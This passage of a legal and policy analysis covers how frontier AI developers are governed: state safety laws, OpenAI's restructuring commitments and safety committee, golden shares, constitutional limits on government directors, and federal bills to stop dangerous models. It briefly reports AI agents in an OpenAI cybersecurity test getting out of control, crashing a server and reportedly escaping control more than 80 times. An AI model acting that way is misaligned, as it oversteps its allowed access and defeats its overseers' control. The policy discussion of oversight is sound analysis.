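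The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific promise. A judge might interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as judges often do with contracts, but would hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule. Either way, a developer's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time.

### Can companies simply rewrite their promises?

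Anthropic's experience supports the objection that these laws bind companies only to promises they can change. On 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company removed its pledge to pause. It published the new policy with its reasons, which is all SB 53 requires of a company that changes its framework.

The pledge may not have been part of the framework that California enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. A developer can therefore put its strongest promises in a document that it has no statutory duty to follow. It still can't lie about those promises, because the rule against misleading statements covers everything it says about managing catastrophic risk.

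Supporters reply that the laws discourage companies from weakening their frameworks, because a company must do so publicly and explain why, and customers, employees and legislators can respond. Anthropic drew criticism after publishing its change but did not reverse it. Auditors do little to discourage such changes, since they check whether a company follows its framework, but they do make it riskier for a company to keep an impressive framework and ignore it.

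Whistleblower protection is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the company's safety framework. A safety employee can report a serious danger even if the company has deleted every promise about it. In California, if the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The new protection covers only staff who assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on general employment law.

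The objection is therefore right about the most important decisions, which are how much risk to accept and when to pause, but not about honesty, incident reports and whistleblowers. The statute itself sets those duties, so the company can't change them. Congress could still preempt these duties.

The states could make last-minute changes harder without choosing a risk threshold themselves. For example, a law could provide that a weaker framework takes effect only 60 days after publication and never applies to a model already in testing. New York's new office might be able to use its power to add reporting duties to require earlier notice of changes, but it would probably need a new statute to delay the changes themselves.

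## OpenAI's commitments to two state attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Because it began as a charity, two state attorneys general could bargain over its safety decisions when it reorganised in October 2025. State AI statutes mostly hold a developer to its own rules, but the attorneys general obtained a committee outside the company's board that can halt a release. No official can order the committee to ask for a delay, though its chair has testified that it has formally done so twice.

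### Why OpenAI had to bargain

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for misusing its assets, so the law gives that role to the attorney general. In Delaware, Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises charitable assets held in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

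OpenAI's charity controlled the for-profit subsidiary that developed its models. OpenAI planned to end the charity's oversight of the subsidiary and turn it into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the charity in control.

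OpenAI didn't need a licence to restructure, but either attorney general could have asked a court to block the deal, and a long lawsuit would have worried investors. Both could therefore set conditions for not objecting. California's legal position was open to dispute because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) defended its compliance with the law but did not address how far the office's authority extended. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide that question.

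Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced her statement of no objection the next day. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It keeps control through Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

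### The terms on safety

An ordinary public benefit corporation can weigh profit against safety. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's company charter to state that, on safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest".

The Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop a release. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its leaders (OpenAI, 2024). It is now a committee of the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives any safety information its directors get.

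The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This closes a gap in the state AI statutes, because management can't avoid the committee's control by loosening the thresholds.

The committee's power over training is less clear. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it could argue that pausing a training run is one of the precautions it may require. But the memorandum expressly mentions halting only releases, and OpenAI has not published the contract that might settle the question.

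Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Neither attorney general chooses or approves directors. But OpenAI promised the attorneys general that within a year at least one Foundation director besides Kolter would not sit on the company's board.

California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company;
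- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Foundation directors are available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff are available every quarter. The advance notice requirement does not cover new models, even dangerous ones, so an attorney general could first learn about one from the news.

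### From the attorney general to a release

| Decision | Who makes it | What California's attorney general can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the company's board | the Foundation's board | ask questions, or sue if the Foundation's directors breach their duties |
| What the committee may do | the Foundation's board | receive advance notice of material changes, and object |
| Whether to halt a release | the committee | ask questions, or sue if the company ignores the committee |
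| Who controls the company | the Foundation's board | review the change for 21 days with experts at the Foundation's expense, and sue |

Bonta can subpoena documents from OpenAI, but for almost anything else he needs a judge. Disputes under the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can terminate the memorandum alone. Bonta would have a strong case if the company released a model that the committee had halted. If the committee approved a model he thought dangerous, he would have to show that directors had considered profit or neglected their duties to the charity, and judges rarely second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith.

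The notice period gives the attorney general time to consider a proposed change but no power to veto it. The memorandum refers to him "making the determination" about a change but doesn't require the Foundation to follow that determination. The Foundation can also give up its special shares, which would end several of the commitments.

Bonta also made his non-objection conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. If he found that it hadn't, he could try to reopen the deal, but a judge would hesitate to unwind a restructuring that investors had relied on.

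### Two delays and the pauses of 2026

In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes the testimony and accepts it as evidence that the committee can use its powers. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why, and a delay that management readily accepted is only a mild test of those powers.

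No public account of the Hugging Face intrusion in July shows whether anyone told the committee at the time. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

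In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing as its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. The committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably approved Astra or at least chose not to stop it.

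OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Management can make such decisions itself, so these decisions alone don't show that the committee used its power. Clearer evidence would be the committee refusing a release that executives wanted.

The committee gained a more sceptical member in September, when Paul Christiano joined it and the Foundation's board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the government's testing body CAISI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board,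 so his appointment appears to meet the promise of a second separate director. However, the memorandum calls for a "current" director, which could mean someone already serving in 2025.

### Bonta goes to court

Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and issued a subpoena at the end of the month. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. On 16 November, Bonta sued both the company and the Foundation, the charity that is supposed to restrain it.

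In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, the regular meetings have not given his office the "timely information" OpenAI promised in the memorandum.

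Bonta wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

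The complaint's first page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses, so Bonta could bring similar claims against a developer that had never been a charity. If he wins, the court could regulate how OpenAI tests its models, where the committee's power is least certain.

Jennings had also said publicly that she was ready to sue. After the 2025 deal, Not For Private Gain quoted her as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Press reports of Bonta's lawsuit do not mention any similar action by Delaware.

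### Is the Foundation's control real?

The critics mainly object that the same people sit on both boards. Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. In July 2026 OpenAI added two more people to both boards, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are significant OpenAI customers.

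The directors must ignore profit when they make "safety and security" decisions, but OpenAI has not published a definition of the term, which makes the overlap matter more. For example, directors could treat a decision to give more computing power to monitoring agents as a budget question rather than a safety question, and then they may weigh shareholders' returns. When the critics reviewed OpenAI's main safety framework in September, it had not changed since April 2025 and didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release.

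The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Enforcement is expensive too. The clause requiring the Foundation to reimburse Bonta's office covers reviews of major changes, such as a sale of control, but not investigations of safety incidents. The state has to find its own experts and pay for a lawsuit against one of the world's richest companies.

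Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further in October 2025, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony is partial evidence against this claim, because a board with no influence probably could not have delayed two models.

Bonta defended the deal in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), saying his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He has a good case when the deal is compared with OpenAI's first plan, which would have left the charity with no control over safety. One advantage of shared directors is that they hear about the company's problems directly. The memorandum also requires annual training on their separate duties to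 each board.

Still, the critics seem right that the committee is poorly equipped for its job. Christiano brings expertise and some independence, but a part-time committee without its own investigators may not notice a problem that OpenAI's engineers have missed or decided to tolerate. Extra staff and a published definition of safety decisions would help, and the Foundation could ask for both without a new law. In a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, a coalition urged Bonta to check, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight.

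### Companies that were never charities

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it started as a for-profit company, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose, but investors who want faster growth have little reason to sue. Anthropic wrote the rules of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without having to negotiate with a state official. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is an ordinary corporation rather than a public benefit corporation.

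Even with OpenAI, the attorneys general had the most leverage when the company needed them not to object. They would have another chance to bargain if a share sale changed the Foundation's voting rights, but a routine model release doesn't give them one. Founders of new AI companies can avoid this kind of supervision by never setting up a charity, and OpenAI's experience gives them a reason to avoid setting one up.

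## Government-appointed directors and golden shares in the United States

The two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it had started as a charity, but a government can also gain legal power inside an ordinary company. It can take a golden share, which lets it legally veto some of the company's decisions, or a right to name directors. President Trump has had both at U.S. Steel since June 2025. No frontier AI developer has publicly granted either, so the evidence on how they work comes from other industries.

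### Ten decisions that need the President's consent

Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase as a threat to national security. Trump let it go ahead in June 2025, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and give the government a golden share. The share has no economic value, but it carries one board seat and a set of vetoes. The company's charter from that month, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes, requires written consent before U.S. Steel can:

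1. change its charter;
2. change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States;
3. reduce, waive or delay the investments it has promised;
4. close, idle or sell its Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for temporary idling or events beyond its control;
5. depart from the government's recommendations on trade actions;
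6. make a significant purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
7. let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a published index;
8. accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions;
9. cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
10. make major changes to its sources of steel and raw materials in the United States, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers.

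Anything on this list that the company does without consent is legally void. While Donald J. Trump is president, the charter requires his consent by name. At other times the Treasury and Commerce departments decide, according to S&P Global. Techdirt objected that a normal security review would give such power to agencies with expertise, not to a named politician.

In November 2025, Trump delegated the consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, to the board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). The companies had described the seat as one for an "independent" director, but this evidently did not require independence from the government.

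The legal basis is Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a committee of federal agencies (CFIUS) review foreign purchases of American businesses and attach conditions. A Harvard Law Review article, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, argues that the share stands on "solid legal ground". Courts can't review the President's finding that a purchase threatens national security. They can examine the conditions, but the government defines the threat the conditions must address. A company can still bring constitutional claims. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that an affected company must receive notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

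This law requires a foreign buyer or investor, so it is of limited use against a frontier developer. The article also found that the steel share affected none of the company's substantive constitutional rights. But an AI developer, unlike a steelmaker, could argue that a veto over releasing a model restricts speech.

### The Granite City plant

In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City Works in Illinois but keep paying the roughly 800 workers. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned the chief executive, David Burritt, told him he wouldn't allow the plant to stop, and said Trump would use the golden share. On 19 September the company announced that the plant would keep processing slabs.

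The White House said it had blocked U.S. Steel's plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press article *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (2025). U.S. Steel said only that it had "found a solution" and refused to discuss its conversations with officials.

It isn't clear that the plan needed consent. The charter protected Granite City from closure or idling, but exempted temporary idling. The steelworkers' union accused U.S. Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, and the company replied that it was fully complying. Because U.S. Steel backed down, nobody had to settle the question.

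Accounts differ on whether the government used its power. The Harvard Law Review article treats the episode as a veto. Burritt said in April 2026 that the share had not altered the company's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026). In June, Lutnick first said the government had used the share "a little bit" and then indicated that it hadn't needed to, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. The White House had reason to take credit, and Burritt had reason to appear independent. But the company changed its plan within days of Lutnick's call, which makes the White House's version more convincing.

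The threat of a veto was enough to make the company back down, even though the government had not yet filled its board seat. Trump appointed Shapiro two months later.

The power of a golden share in an AI developer would similarly depend on the wording of its list of decisions that need government consent, which could cover releases but not training. A veto over changes to Anthropic's safety framework would have given an official a say when the company dropped its pledge to pause.

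### A larger stake with less control

In August 2025 the government also agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which made it Intel's largest shareholder. But Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special rights to information, and would vote with Intel's board on most shareholder matters. The government therefore has far less formal control over Intel's decisions than over U.S. Steel's, even though it paid nothing for its share in U.S. Steel.

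The Intel stake gives the government a financial interest in the company's success. A similar stake in an AI developer would create a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from a release that its officials might need to stop.

### Comsat's three presidential directors

Congress let the President appoint directors to a private company's board long before the steel deal. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for Comsat, a profit-making company that would run the American part of a global satellite system. The President appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The act stated that Comsat was not a government agency.

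Under ordinary corporate law, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever appointed them, so the directors the President appointed to Comsat's board could not simply follow his wishes. The same applies to Shapiro at U.S. Steel. Kimmitt, however, can refuse consent purely for the government's reasons, much as a shareholder can normally vote in its own interest. The Harvard Law Review article compares the golden share to a principal-agent relationship in which the company owes the government some loyalty, but this comparison fits the veto better than the board seat.

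In practice, a government director may find it hard to ignore the official who appointed him. Under Trump's letter, Shapiro's appointment lasts as long as he is a federal employee, unless Trump directs otherwise. Shapiro could therefore lose his seat by losing his job at the Commerce Department.

A director appointed by the President to an AI developer's board could properly vote against a dangerous release, since a catastrophe would also ruin the company. Voting against the release of a safe model because the President disliked the developer's politics would breach the director's duty. The director would have more room to consider the public interest at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

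Directors who hold a minority of seats rarely decide a vote. With all fifteen Comsat directors present, the President's three needed five other votes to win. They could decide the vote if the telephone companies and the other shareholders were evenly divided, but not if the two groups agreed. U.S. Steel had seven directors in July 2025, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025), so Shapiro's vote would be one of eight if nobody left.

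Even so, a director sees board papers and can question executives before a decision. That could help at an AI developer, where officials might otherwise learn of a dangerous model only after its release. But directors have to protect the company's confidential information, so a director couldn't freely pass those papers to an agency.

### When a company becomes part of the government

The Constitution mostly restricts governments, not private companies. The artist Michael Lebron sued Amtrak, the passenger railway company, after it refused to display his billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. The billboard criticised the politics of the Coors brewing family. Amtrak argued that it was a private company, and Congress had stated in the statute creating Amtrak that it was not a government agency.

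The Supreme Court ruled for Lebron in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). It held that a company is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if three conditions are met:

- the government created it by a special law;
- its purpose is to further governmental objectives;
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

The President then appointed six of Amtrak's nine directors. The Supreme Court said that a government can't escape its constitutional duties by "simply resorting to the corporate form". In 2015 it also treated Amtrak as governmental under the Constitution's separation of powers.

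In 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae had not become part of the government, because the government's control over it was not permanent. Congress had created Fannie Mae by statute, and a federal agency had run it as conservator since 2008.

### Officers and the power to dismiss them

If directors exercise federal power, the Constitution's Appointments Clause also limits who may choose them. The President appoints "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint lower-ranking officers. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer. Because the Federal Election Commission enforced election law, congressional leaders could not choose its members.

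In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court applied the test to judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It classified them as officers because they held continuing positions established by law and had significant powers over hearings. The agency's staff had appointed them, which was unconstitutional, so the investment adviser who had challenged his judge won a new hearing.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that two layers of protection from dismissal left the President with too little control over the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors. The board is by statute a private nonprofit corporation, but both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss the board's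 members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for good cause. The Court struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue.

The Supreme Court went much further in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In 2025 Trump had fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, telling them only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 and ruled that Congress could not protect the commissioners from removal at will. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies survives only in the idea that this rule need not cover an agency with "no part of the executive power".

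Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress, such as courts and the Federal Reserve, may not carry executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners, had argued that independence lets such bodies decide "on the merits".

### An AI developer with presidential directors

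If Congress passed a law letting the President appoint three of the nine directors of a large AI developer, those three would need two other directors' votes to win a majority. The company would almost certainly remain private under *Lebron*, because the President would not appoint most of the board. The three directors probably wouldn't be officers of the United States either, since their authority over the company's models would come from corporate law. Congress could then probably give them fixed terms, as it did for Comsat's presidential directors.

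With five seats, the President's directors could win any ordinary vote if they agreed. Whether the developer became part of the government would depend on how the President got the power to fill those seats. If Congress created the company to develop AI for public purposes and gave the President permanent power to appoint the five directors, the company would meet all three conditions in *Lebron*.

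The First Amendment would then restrict how the company treated its users. The company couldn't cut off a customer for criticising the President. It could probably still block requests for help with a biological weapon, but it would have to justify its filters under constitutional rules that don't apply to private developers. It would also have a much weaker claim if the government retaliated against it, since one part of the government can't easily assert speech rights against another.

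If an existing developer instead gave the President five board seats by contract, as part of a deal like U.S. Steel's, the company would not meet the first condition in *Lebron*, because Congress would not have created it. A court might extend *Lebron* to stop the government from evading the Constitution, but a judge who applied the case literally would treat the developer as private. The President could then control its safety decisions without the limits that apply to a government agency.

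The five directors wouldn't be officers just because the company was governmental. Deciding which models to train may be only a business decision, but requiring other developers to submit models for testing would be an exercise of significant federal authority. If the company had that power, the four directors elected by shareholders would be a serious problem, because they wouldn't have been appointed the way the Constitution requires.

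In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck down a law that let Amtrak help write performance standards affecting the freight railways whose tracks it used. The court held that giving a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors violated due process. A state-backed AI developer could face the same objection if it set safety rules for its rivals.

Congress might want to give the five directors fixed terms so that they could refuse an unsafe order. After *Slaughter*, courts would probably not uphold that protection if the directors exercised executive power. The company could argue that building AI models is commercial work, but it would have to persuade a court to go beyond the exceptions Roberts named. Congress would therefore find it hard to put public appointees in charge of a frontier developer while keeping them independent of the President.

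### Proposals for public ownership

Some proposals would give the public a share of the profits but no control. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of the market value of large companies, paid in shares. A national fund would distribute money and shares to every adult citizen. This could spread the wealth from AI widely, but a citizen with a few shares would have no practical way to stop a model.

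In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought leading developers might work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon, and didn't expect them to be literally nationalised.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. It proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading companies, not public shares or board seats. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke thought full public ownership was unlikely. They expected officials to combine narrower controls and tighten them as the perceived danger grew.

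Supporters of a centralised project argue that it would end the race between Western developers. If one project had a large lead, its managers could stop to fix a safety problem without fearing that an American rival would overtake them. This would solve the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its pledge.

The research group Forethought weighed this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and concluded against centralisation. It was mainly concerned that a single project would give a few people extraordinary power, with no competing developer to check them. A single project might also intensify the race with China.

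A president who named five of the nine directors at every leading developer would gain much the same power as the head of a single project, even though the companies would stay separate. Naming three of nine at each would carry less risk of abuse, but those directors couldn't stop a release that all the other directors supported.

### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

The President has no legal right to choose the executives of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. But in November 2026 he helped get its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reinstated.

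Huang resigned on 12 November, days after admitting to an affair with a woman American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board had been preparing to remove him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump publicly called for his return on 22 November, while Vice President JD Vance pressed directors to agree. The next day the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

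Trump confirmed the intervention to CNBC, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said. He declined to say whether he had called into the board's meeting. Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* reports that Nvidia acknowledged receiving input from senior officials, but said it had also held several discussions with Huang and was satisfied with his candour.

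The directors had business reasons to change their minds. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and many employees and investors had signed a petition for his return. The government also assured the directors that his return posed no national security risk, which no one else could do. For a board worried about foreign intelligence, this assurance may have mattered more than Trump's public appeal.

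The directors knew that the government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, though no report describes a threat. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, and the Justice Department was investigating possible export violations by Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer.

Trump's motives are open to question because he owns Nvidia shares, which rose more than 31% on the day of the reinstatement. He said the previous week's stock market fall had "probably" influenced his thinking. Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner". Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

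The dispute at Nvidia did not concern model safety, but a president could put similar pressure on an AI developer's board to dismiss a chief executive who refused to release a model, or to keep a chief executive the directors no longer trusted. The board would be legally free to refuse.

Directors sometimes resist government demands. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately over his ties to Chinese companies. Intel's board kept Tan, and about two weeks later the company agreed to sell the government a stake.

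## Bills in Congress that would let officials stop a model

No federal statute expressly lets an official stop an AI model because it is dangerous. Several bills and drafts from 2026 would create that power, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. They would replace improvised methods, such as the June export order, with a stop order that officials could issue under stated conditions, with some role for a court.

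### Two House bills and two drafts

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. After a "covered incident", the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder step. The order must be proportionate, but the bill sets no expiry date for it.

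Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much longer because it would also make most of the duties in the state safety laws federal. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. A developer that had also spent $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which no state does.

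The largest developers, with $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, puts the number of such developers at roughly five. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a judgement Illinois's auditors don't have to make. The developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill sets no express penalty for declining to follow them. The Commerce Secretary would need to issue an emergency order to make the developer comply.

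In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune was negotiating a third bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. In September the text was not public, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

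Anthropic has drafted a fourth bill, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to order it. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

On 29 September, the day Trump signed his voluntary accord with six companies, opponents blocked a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

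| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | the government (agency not reported) | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Trigger | a covered incident has occurred | imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | officials judge the model unsafe | near-term risk on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape |
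| Orders available | stop the model answering, cut off users, shut it down | suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | block release | halt release or use |
| Penalty for disobeying | up to $20 million a day | up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful | not reported | not reported |
| Court's role | D.C. Circuit can review the order | Washington's district court reviews final orders, but not provisional ones alone | the company can sue in federal court | the judge decides first |
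| Effect on state law | leaves state safety laws alone | displaces rules on transparency, audits and incident reports; November revision would keep stronger ones | overrides state AI laws | overrides some state laws on the same three subjects |

### Approval, agency order or injunction

Under pre-market approval, a company cannot release a model until an official approves it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) bases such a system on aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as pre-market approval and notes that the department already runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers.

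Requiring approval before release makes it more likely that a safe model stays off the market. Officials will be blamed if a model they approve causes a disaster, but nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a model they held back. Approval also makes a dangerous model less likely to reach the public, provided the tests can find the danger. It does not protect against a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

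Both House bills rely on agency orders, so a company may go ahead with a model until an official intervenes. The most likely mistakes are failing to act at all and issuing an order based on thin evidence or a political grudge, which can happen because the official acts first and defends the decision later.

An injunction puts the burden of proof on the government from the start. Unjustified stops should be rarer because the President can't dismiss a federal judge, but officials may go to court too late or fail to persuade a judge who has never worked on AI. But once asked, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side. The greater obstacle in Anthropic's draft is that the government must prove a foreseeable, near-term catastrophe from one of three causes. Nathan Calvin's complaint that the draft sets an enormously high bar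 is fair, although the FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and dollar thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act tries to limit abuse with deadlines:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.
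3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
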